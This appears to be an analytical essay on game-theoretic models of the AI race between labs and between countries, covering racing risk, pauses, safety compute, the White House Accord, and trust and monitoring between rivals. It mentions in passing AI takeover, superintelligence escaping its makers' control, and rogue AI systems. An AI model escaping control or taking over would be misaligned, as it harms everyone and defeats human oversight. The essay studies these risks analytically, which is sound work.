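The risk under a common rule stays low throughout, while the risk from racing ranges from 44 to 89 percent. Most changes that make the race fiercer have little effect, because the main scenario is already close to the fastest possible race. A lab can put at most 95 percent of its computing power into capability research, and even that maximum shortens the takeoff only from 18 to 14.6 months.

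At 95 percent, a lab has nothing left for its customers. Labs in the model can accept this because their payoff excludes revenue earned during the takeoff. Real labs need that revenue, so the rows at the maximum probably overstate how fast they would move.

**The number of labs.** A single lab has no rivals, so it behaves as it would under the common rule and the risk is 6 percent. A second lab adds 47 percentage points, a third adds 22, a fourth adds 6, and a fifth adds nothing. In this scenario, merging from five labs to four would not change the risk, while merging from three to two would lower it from 75 to 53 percent. Polborn also finds that the second competitor increases the danger most, though in that model later ones reduce it.

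These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the saving that labs require for a month of delay is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. A fourth lab would raise the risk from 75 to 84 percent if speeds did not change. Labs are slightly more careful when there are four of them than when there are three, but this offsets only part of the increase.

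The same numbers give a critical market size under a different baseline, in which each lab would keep its existing business if nobody built AGI, instead of getting nothing. With three labs, a racing lab's average payoff without a catastrophe is worth two businesses, its own plus the equivalent of another from its chance at the prize. After accounting for a 75 percent risk of catastrophe and some discounting, the lab expects about 0.48 of a business, less than the one it already has. It expects about 1.1 businesses with two labs and about 0.3 with four.

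On this measure, the race has negative expected value once there are three labs. Leaving would not help a lab, because if its two rivals kept their speed, it would expect at most 0.4 of a business. The cutoff between two and three labs is rough, since the labs' speeds come from Gan's original payoffs. A modest loss beyond the business itself would also erase the thin margin with two labs.

Halving the head start, k, lowers the risk to 49 percent, almost as far as a common rule with a 12-month limit does. Gan says arriving first might not settle who leads, partly because customers can switch to a later model. Measures that make switching easier could therefore slow the race, although Gan doesn't test any.

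The condition for accepting delay depends on k multiplied by s, the prize's share of industry value, so halving s has the same effect as halving k. The share halves when the prize is worth one lab's business instead of three.

**Safety research.** Labs race faster when safety research is either more or less productive than in the main scenario. If it is less productive, a month of delay adds little protection, so labs have less reason to wait. If it is more productive, the risk is already lower, so an extra month removes less of it. Doubling productivity would lower the risk from 75 to 32 percent if labs kept their speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 44 percent.

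If safety research is half as productive as in the main scenario, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same speed. If it achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

Raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes half of the learning in the main scenario needs no dedicated computing power and the other half rises with the square root of the safety share. With safety at 25 percent, labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research.

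Labs race harder when the takeoff is short, because the danger per month is higher and finishing early avoids more of it. Following the common rule takes a similar time in every case, from 65 months when the full-speed takeoff is 12 months to 84 months when it is 36.

### Where the calibration fails

Under some assumptions, no value of k makes labs choose a 50 percent research share. The fit fails if any one of these holds:

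- The full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months.
- The full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent.
- A 12-month pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49 percent. The main scenario assumes 40 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having models in use. The main scenario assumes half.

The limit on takeoff length is a problem because the median forecasts that Gan cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months. With a 9-month takeoff, finishing a month sooner avoids so much exposure that a 50 percent share would be a lab's worst choice. It would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as possible. If k keeps its original value, labs still race, at 95 percent, and the risk is 77 percent.

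The 40 percent figure in the third condition has a weak basis too. The AI Futures Project gave it as the risk under a system where independent assessors judge each company's danger and the government caps that danger. Gan applies it instead to a simple 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be.

Some readers will find a 75 percent risk implausibly high. Gan repeats the analysis at 25 percent, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. Racing labs accept a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by 1.7 percent, which is 6.9 times what the common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the 75 percent case. The contest explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, for an average of 44 percent,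 so the labs' failure to count all of their hazard becomes the larger cause.

Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, below the point where the calibration fails. At a full-speed risk of 10 percent, a month of delay saves only 0.63 percent of hazard, so labs would go faster than the scenario assumes even without a contest. Gan reasonably argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which also cover slower and safer futures, but the argument doesn't establish how much higher.

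The 50 percent research share matters less. If Gan fits k to a share of 25 percent instead, the racing risk is 66 percent, and at 75 percent it is 79 percent. The true share may well be above 50 percent. Gan reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that, according to one lab's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the scenario.

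### When one lab holds back

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs commits to a slower pace and the other two respond. The last column applies Gan's contest formula to the resulting arrival dates.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk | Risk if the limit bound every lab | Restrained lab's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
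| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In each case, applying the limit to one lab achieves between 27 and 30 percent of the risk reduction from applying it to all three. Most of this reduction comes from the restrained lab's own share of the hazard. If one lab slowed to 0.06 percent and its rivals did not respond, the risk would fall to about 61 percent, so the rivals' response contributes only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

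By Gan's payoff formula, a lab that cuts its research share to 5 percent reduces its own expected payoff by only a few percent, because a better chance of avoiding catastrophe makes up for most of the lost chance at the prize. Cutting the share to 0.06 percent reduces the payoff by about a fifth. A lab that cared even slightly about harm to others might therefore accept the 5 percent limit, which would lower everyone's risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

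When one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more labs, extra speed also raises its chance of winning by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that in a race of n labs, when one holds back slightly, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times one lab's business and speed up if it is worth less.

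With two labs, that number is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, it is 3, which equals the value in the main scenario, so rivals hardly react to a small step. With four, it is 8, and a small step could make the others speed up if they were not already at full speed.

### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the common rule's pace even without any limit on speed. Gan calls this open source, although it does not require labs to release their models.

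Publication removes the contest, because no lab can get ahead, and makes each lab count its hazard in full. With three labs, research that would have brought one lab's AGI forward by a month brings everyone's forward by a third of a month. The lab gains a third as much from arriving sooner and still causes a third of the total increase in hazard. The two factors of a third cancel, so the condition for accepting delay is h ≥ r, as under the common rule.

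Gan regards this as an ideal case. If labs published after six months, the lab that made a discovery would still have a six-month lead, which multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Labs could also keep some research private. Published findings would reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

The AI Futures Project favours a narrower version for the same reason. It thinks publishing all AI research would be less attractive if the United States did it alone than under an international agreement, though this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. For domestic regulation, it proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25 percent, to safety research and publish the results.

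A regulator would then not have to decide which research counts as safety research. A company that used this computing power to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might keep their best systems out of the experiments to avoid revealing how they work, which would make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project would set the minimum at about 5 percent at first and raise it if the research proved useful for safety without advancing capabilities too much.

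### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

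The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much by going faster. But if audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if there were also a common rule. The signatories left open turning the four layers into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still let each lab choose its speed.

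This conclusion depends on treating safety and speed as separate decisions. The accord also calls for companies to fix the problems that auditors find. If a lab had to stop training until it had fixed them, the audits would slow it down, which Gan's model cannot represent.

Much would then depend on the auditors. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, so that those who do the work properly don't lose business to those who don't. Gan does not model audit quality, and notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

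Some of the public supported going further. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

A voluntary promise to go slower would not hold in Gan's model. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25 percent, while a lab acting alone would need a cut of 8.3 percent to justify the wait, so every signatory would gain by speeding up again. The AI Futures Project likewise calls voluntary agreements between labs fragile, because one defection could send everyone back to racing.

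Such a promise might also raise legal problems, since competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on. Gan notes that even the signatories' plan to meet regularly to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and suggests distinguishing standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But a limit on research would delay better products for customers, and the model can't be used to weigh that harm because it doesn't include prices or demand.

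## When stopping becomes rational: harm, trust and observation

In the two-firm example, with a prize of 100 and a shared loss of 300, each firm raced whatever it expected its rival to do. Suppose instead that each firm would lose 500 in a catastrophe, while the prize stays at 100 and the probability of catastrophe stays at 20 percent.

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival races | Rival stays out |
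|---|---|---|
| It races | −60 | −20 |
| It stays out | −100 | 0 |

A lone racer now expects to lose 20, because its expected prize of 80 no longer covers its expected loss of 100. A firm that is sure its rival will stay out should therefore stay out too, so it is an equilibrium for both to stay out. But it is still an equilibrium for both to race, because a firm whose rival races expects −60 if it races too and −100 if it stays out.

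Stopping can become rational when the loss, D, is large enough that a lone racer no longer expects to gain. A lone racer's expected prize is 80 and its expected loss is a fifth of D, so it breaks even when D is 400. Below 200, both firms expect to gain from a race. Between 200 and 400 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both are certain to race although both would do better if neither did. Above 400 they lose even more by racing, but both could stop without being forced to.

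The critical number of firms leads to the same conclusion. With a fixed catastrophe probability, it is (1 − p)V/(pD), which equals 1 at a loss of 400 and 0.8 at a loss of 500. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the critical number falls below one, at which point even a firm with no competitors would rather not build AGI.

### How much trust restraint needs

A firm is seldom sure what its rival will do. With a loss of 500, racing is better by 40 if the rival races and worse by 20 if the rival stays out. If the rival races with probability b, the firm should race when 40b > 20(1 − b), or when b is above one third.

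| Shared loss | A firm races if it thinks its rival's chance of racing is above |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0% (it always races) |
| 450 | 20% |
| 500 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 93% |

If its rival races, a firm gains 40 by racing too, whatever the size of the loss. But the harm from racing when the rival would have stayed out grows with the loss, so a larger loss lets a firm hold back with less trust in its rival. When the loss is 3,000, the firm needs only a 7 percent chance that its rival will hold back too.

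More competitors make trust harder. Suppose the loss is still 500 and a firm has several rivals, each equally likely to race and deciding independently. With two rivals, the firm races if it thinks each has more than about a 19 percent chance of racing. With four, the threshold falls to about 10 percent, because only one of them has to race to create the danger. Adding competitors can therefore start a race even if extra racers don't make catastrophe more likely.

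### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if countries believe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, they should prefer that nobody builds it. That advantage is the usual reason given for racing, but a technology that powerful could also provoke a pre-emptive attack, escape its makers' control, or let the few people in charge of it end democracy at home. The paper therefore argues that people who think such a race is inevitable are wrong to call it a prisoner's dilemma, as they often do.

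Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each side would hold back if it expected the other to, and race otherwise. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make cooperation better even against a racing rival.) With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine. They conclude that verification can work even if it is far from perfect.

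The conclusion depends on the numbers. In the two-firm game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if

p > V/(V + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a trust problem arises only when the probability of catastrophe is above 50 percent. The threshold falls to 25 percent if the catastrophe is three times as bad, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 5 percent if it is 19 times as bad. A company leader who puts the probability at 10 percent thus faces a trust problem only if a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. It is easy to accept that a catastrophe would be that bad if the loss includes everyone's life, but this is less obvious for a leader who hopes that AGI will cure ageing, since winning may then seem worth almost as much as survival.

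One optimistic firm is enough to start the race. Suppose the loss is 500 and one of the two firms thinks the probability of catastrophe is only 10 percent. It expects +40 from racing alone, so it races whatever its rival does. The other firm still puts the probability at 20 percent and would have preferred mutual restraint, but it joins in because its rival is racing.

Advocates of racing also stress the harm of losing. Suppose, as in the variation on Tan's model, that a firm loses K if its rival builds safe AGI. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, because neither firm loses K if neither races. But each firm must then trust the other much more. With K at 100, a firm races if it thinks its rival has more than a 20 percent chance of racing, instead of 33 percent. If defeat is as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold is about 8 percent. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe such a case,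 in which a country sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if the country holds back. If the country thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it will build.

The argument for restraint is stronger if the loser's system is dangerous too. With a loss of 500, a firm does better to leave the race to its rival if its own entry would raise the probability of catastrophe above about 27 percent, compared with 31 percent when the loss was 300. Two systems that each had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would bring the total to 36 percent, so neither firm would race, even if they did not trust each other.

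### The choice to enter and a race under way

Abraham and colleagues find a similar switch for two countries, but in their model one of the two is certain to build AGI. Each country chooses only whether to develop it carefully or hastily. Suppose the country that gets AGI first receives 100 and the other receives 20. A careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating a hasty one, and countries at the same pace have equal chances. Haste by either country does the same expected harm to both.

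| One country's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, shared cost of 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Hasty, shared cost of 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Careful, shared cost of 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Hasty, shared cost of 30 | 50 | 30 |

Being hasty against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points. The payoff is 100 for coming first and 20 for coming second, so the increase is worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20. If the shared cost is less than 20, haste is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 20, both being careful is also an equilibrium. In general, the threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B) = c, where x is the careful country's chance of beating a hasty one, A and B are the payoffs from coming first and second, and c is the shared cost.

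This seems to contradict Tan's finding that the size of the loss cannot deter a player from deploying AGI. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, whereas in a race under way the opponent's acceleration is "the default". This corresponds to the right-hand column of the table, where haste gains 20 whether the shared cost is 10 or 30. Each result is therefore correct for the situation it covers. It is still disputed whether a player that is already racing can get back to the left-hand column. To do so, its rival would have to notice it slowing down, and slow down as well, before AGI arrives.

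Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each could adopt a grim trigger strategy, staying careful until the other is hasty and then being hasty forever. Suppose the shared cost is 10, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and the countries earn the same in the meantime whatever they do. A country that is hasty first has a one-round advantage before its rival responds, which is worth 10 percent of 20, or 2. But it also makes the cost of 10 certain, because both will be hasty when AGI eventually arrives. So both stay careful, although the same payoffs produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once.

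A round here is the time a rival takes to notice and respond. With these numbers, restraint breaks down when AGI has more than a 50 percent chance of arriving within that time. Countries would therefore need to detect cheating faster as AGI came closer. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because a country cannot punish haste that it doesn't detect.

Observation can also keep the firms from racing in the original example, where the loss is 300. A firm that breaks a pact expects +20 if its rival never notices. If the rival notices early enough to join on equal terms, the firm expects −20. The rival's threat to join is believable because it would rather race than stay out. A firm therefore expects to lose by cheating if the chance that its rival notices in time is more than one half.

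*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game where they sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Allowing repeated play, powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes their rivalry worse. As in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, cooperation becomes possible when the danger to both sides is large enough. Root adds this danger as an existential risk that accumulates over time.

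### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other and decide at every moment whether to stop for good. A firm that has stopped earns less from its existing technology if its rival pulls ahead. The hazard of a disaster that would end all profits rises as the leading technology advances, and falls to zero once both firms have stopped.

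Each firm weighs the profit it would gain from further development against the hazard. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent from then on but carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. If its rival stood still, the work would be worth doing until the monthly hazard reached 3 percent.

That point is also the furthest the race can go when firms see each other's decisions immediately. If both have reached it and one stops, the other gains nothing by continuing against a rival that has actually stopped, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. If it continued, its rival would keep pace and take part of the profit that made continuing attractive. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument works for any number of firms, because the last one still developing would stop, the one before it knows this, and so on back to the first.

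A limit on the race does not make it safe. In one of their examples, two firms share a market that grows with their technology. Each unit of progress raises the value of the market at a rate of 30 percent. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit and grows at a rate of 40 percent. The parameter γ measures how strongly customers prefer the better product, and the race can go no further than

(1/0.4) × log((0.3 + γ/2)/0.2)

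The last column of the table adds up the hazard on the way to that limit.

| γ | Effect of a one-unit lead on a firm's share relative to its rival's | Furthest technology level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | Multiplied by 1.6 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | Multiplied by 2.7 | 3.5 | 78% |

When γ is 1, there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue to level 3.5. With a discount rate of 10 percent, each then expects to earn about 7.3 times its initial profit over the whole future. Each would have earned 10 times its initial profit if both had stopped at the start, and about 10.5 times if both had stopped at level 1. So the firms race at an expected loss compared with stopping at the start, even though they see everything and either could stop at any time. If one firm stopped early, its rival would continue, because below the limit a lead is still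 worth the danger.

### When news arrives late

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind in the meantime and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the hazard is already so high that each firm wants to stop if the other does. Measured in years, a disaster arrives after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. In multiples of current annual profit, a firm expects:

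- 10 if both stop now
- 1.18 if both race until a disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices

A firm that stops first is betting that its rival will notice before a disaster. Stopping first is better than racing forever unless the rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice, which is surprisingly long when a disaster is expected in one year. With a 15-year average delay, the rival has only a one-in-16 chance of noticing in time, but a payoff of 10 is so much better than 1.18 that the chance is worth taking. In every equilibrium, both firms eventually stop unless a disaster comes first, except when the average delay is longer than 15 years, where racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

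They may not stop soon, though. If the average delay is one year, the firm that stops first expects about 4.7, while a firm whose rival has just stopped expects about 6.9 if it continues until it hears the news. Each would therefore prefer the other to stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out hurts both sides and whoever holds out longer wins. Here both firms continue past the point where they would have stopped if each could see immediately what the other was doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay, so it shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

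### A rival that might never stop

Both firms in that example know that the other is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might have a fanatical rival, one that will race on whatever happens. The result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. With an average delay of two years, and the other numbers as before, there are three zones:

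- **Below about 9 percent**, nobody stops and disaster is certain.
- **Between about 9 and 17 percent**, two willing firms may stop together at once, or may race until disaster. Both are equilibria.
- **Above about 17 percent**, stopping first becomes worth the gamble, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be willing as not, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most about 4 percent.

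Faster detection can make things worse before it helps. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years, two willing firms can stop together at an agreed moment. If the delay is one year, they can't, so both race until disaster. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about seven months.

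Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can help or hurt, because firms can stop in two ways. If they have agreed to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to carry on briefly until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news shortens that wait, so more firms would check and the agreement fails. If one firm stops first and hopes that its rival will follow, faster news only helps. At intermediate speeds, news travels fast enough to break the agreement but too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile.

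In this example, the danger arises only if each firm thinks there is roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Less trusting firms couldn't have stopped together anyway, and for more trusting ones, going first becomes worthwhile before the agreement fails. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about partial monitoring between rivals that deeply distrust each other, but a poor reason to avoid monitoring in general.

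In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that learns a rival has stopped has a reason to stop as well. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance of capabilities is safest, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what a rival does, so the finding is a weaker argument against monitoring than it may seem.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms slow down, pause and start again instead of stopping for good. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, but more slowly than a racing firm can develop. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above that level. As in Fudenberg and Koh's other model, a disaster costs the firms only their profits.

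Under a strategy called pacing, two tied firms develop only as fast as the safe level rises. If they have gone somewhat beyond it, they pause until it catches up. If one firm has fallen behind, it races to draw even, while the leader either waits immediately or races a little further first. But if safety is too far behind, even firms that follow this strategy race.

Suppose that a firm's progress at full speed raises its profits by 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 30 percent. The safe level rises half as fast as a racing firm develops. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20 percent a year, compared with 10 percent if both pace. The extra 10 points of growth are worth the danger only if the yearly hazard above the safe level is less than 10 percent, in which case firms prefer a race and pacing can't last.

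When a firm's rival is racing anyway, going at full speed instead of half speed adds 25 points to the firm's own profit growth, and the rival's progress hurts it either way. The firm therefore keeps racing if the hazard is below 25 percent. Above that, it would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between 10 and 25 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the two-firm game with a loss of 500.

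The next table adds a 30 percent discount rate, which makes pacing worth 5 times current annual profit. The last two columns, calculated from these numbers with Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, show the longest pause that two firms level in the race would accept to let safety catch up, and the longest time that firms could keep new models hidden without pacing breaking down.

| Yearly hazard above the safe level | Value of racing | Equilibrium | Longest pause | Longest time hidden |
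|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | Racing | None | None |
| 11% | 4.8 | Either | 3 months | 4 months |
| 15% | 4.0 | Either | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 3.3 | Either | 1.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 2.5 | Pacing | 2.3 years | Any |

Pacing is an equilibrium in every row where racing is worth less than 5. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when firms see each other's progress immediately, they can sustain pacing whenever it is worth at least as much to each of them as racing. The firms are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because one that speeds up can't build a lead before its rival responds. They may still end up in the worse equilibrium if each expects the other to race.

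Greater danger makes restraint easier here, the opposite of what Tan found for a player about to deploy. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with the safe level. If that level rose at 80 percent of a racing firm's speed instead of half, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 4 percent, and endless racing would stop being an equilibrium at 10 percent. More patient firms also find pacing easier if the hazard increases with distance from the safe level, because they give more weight to the worse dangers later in a race.

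At a hazard of 15 percent, the example meets a condition under which Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can do better than pacing by taking turns developing beyond the safe level. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because it will get its own. Both firms gain from this cooperation, but it exposes the public to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

### Hidden models and what monitors reveal

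AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far a company has got. A firm that secretly speeds up while its rival is still pacing can build a lead that lasts even after the rival finds out. The last column of the table shows the longest delay in detection at which pacing can still be sustained. At a hazard of 15 percent, the limit is 1.8 years. At 11 percent, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, it is four months.

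These figures assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. If a model could cause a disaster while still inside the company, a secret sprint would be more dangerous for the firm that tried it, which should discourage cheating somewhat. Monitors who looked only at released models would also miss the danger from unreleased ones.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rivals would then learn of that progress sooner, without waiting for a release. A firm slows down only because it expects its rival to do the same, so each would have a reason to want the other evaluated.

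They may be less keen to have one in their own. Katzke and Futerman cite research on why arms control is rare, which found that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal secrets a country needs for its security. They are hopeful about inspections for superintelligence, because they expect a project to build it to look different from ordinary AI work and be separate from the rest of the economy. They accept that this would change if developers could spread training across many data centres or use much less computing power.

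Companies have the same problem with trade secrets, and it may be worse for them if they use the same staff and computers for their most advanced models and their products. An evaluator could tell rivals only whether a company had kept to the agreed pace, and keep everything else confidential. The rivals would have to trust the evaluator instead of each other.

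## How well the assumptions fit real developers

An evaluator can report how fast a company is progressing, but not what its leaders expect to gain by winning or how dangerous they think AGI is, so the models have to assume both. Most assume that the winner takes most of the prize and that all firms agree on the probability of catastrophe.

### How much the winner takes

Some people expect AGI to give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. AGI could do most or all human work, so its owner's economy and technology would advance much faster than anyone else's, and military superiority would follow. If AI also speeds up AI research, a short lead could quickly become a long one.

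These doubts about whether being first may be enough were raised about countries, but most of them apply to companies too. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one just behind it. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. Spies can steal a finished model, and AI companies are unlikely to soon have security good enough to stop a determined government. A country about to lose could sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. If AI improved itself very quickly, people might lose control of it, and then nobody would have the advantage.

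Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game between two countries. On the view they oppose, a country's payoff is 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

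With these numbers, though, racing is never the worse choice. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any doubt about the rival is a reason to race. The case for restraint therefore has to rest on their other claim, that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself and by using agreements or deterrence. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider that unrealistic. That is also the situation in which firms in the cutoff models race at an expected loss.

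Harvard economist Jason Furman told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that the AI race has no finish line. He compares improving the best models to raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. The very best model is important for cybersecurity, espionage and some research, but most customers may manage with a much less capable one.

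Furman also thinks AI companies have less to lock customers in than earlier internet companies did. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing if a friend uses Claude. Switching between the two has also been fairly easy so far. AI companies' valuations and spending are what Furman would expect if one company were going to take most of the market, but Furman considers that outcome "far from certain".

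If the winner takes less of the prize, the critical number of firms is higher. The table extends the earlier prize-sharing example, in which the shared loss equals the prize, to other splits.

| Part of the prize for the winner alone | Critical number of firms | Catastrophe probability with five firms | Expected value for each of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 28.6% | −0.143V |
| 50% | 4.2 | 20% | −0.04V |
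| 20% | 7.5 | 10.5% | +0.074V |
| 10% | 12.7 | 5.9% | +0.129V |

With five firms, the race stops being a losing one when the winner's own part falls below 37.5 percent.

However, firms choose their speed based on the prize they expect, which may not be the one they get. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Leaders who believe one company will capture most of such a market will race as hard as the first row suggests, even if customers later split among several companies.

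Furman's view supports the assumption about the shared loss better than the one about the prize. Furman expects that rogue AI systems would be a problem for everyone, whoever built them.

### Disagreement about the danger

People who study the risk disagree widely about it. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees how likely humanity was to become extinct or permanently disempowered before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The middle half of answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

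The respondents had already decided that such risks deserve attention, so their estimates are probably higher than those of other experts. The question also covered causes other than AI, and some respondents may have allowed for the chance that AGI never arrives. Their answers are therefore only a rough guide to p, the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe once somebody builds it.

Experts outside that circle disagree too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance that AI would cause such an outcome at 10 percent or more. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at between 10 and 50 percent, Yoshua Bengio has warned of a catastrophic impact, and Yann LeCun isn't worried.

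Differences of this size put firms on opposite sides of a cutoff. The next table uses the simplest formula, in which p does not depend on the number of firms, and again sets the loss equal to the prize.

| A leader's estimate of p | Critical number of firms | What that leader expects in a race of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +0.14V |
| 14% | 6.1 | +0.03V |
| 25% | 3 | −0.10V |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40V |

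In an industry of five firms, a leader who thinks the probability is 14 percent expects to gain from the race, and one who thinks it is 25 percent expects to lose. Both still race because each expects to do worse by staying out. An outsider therefore can't tell from a firm's conduct whether its leader expects to gain or lose.

Disagreement does more harm when the loss is large enough for mutual restraint to be possible. If the loss is six times the prize, a leader would race alone only if p were below one in seven, or about 14 percent. About a quarter of the people in the February survey gave an estimate that low. If each firm's leader held the view of a randomly chosen survey respondent, the chance of at least one leader racing alone, which is enough to start a race, would be about 44 percent with two firms and about 76 percent with five.

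Real leaders are probably more optimistic than a random draw, because some of the most worried people leave. Alexander's examples include Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives".

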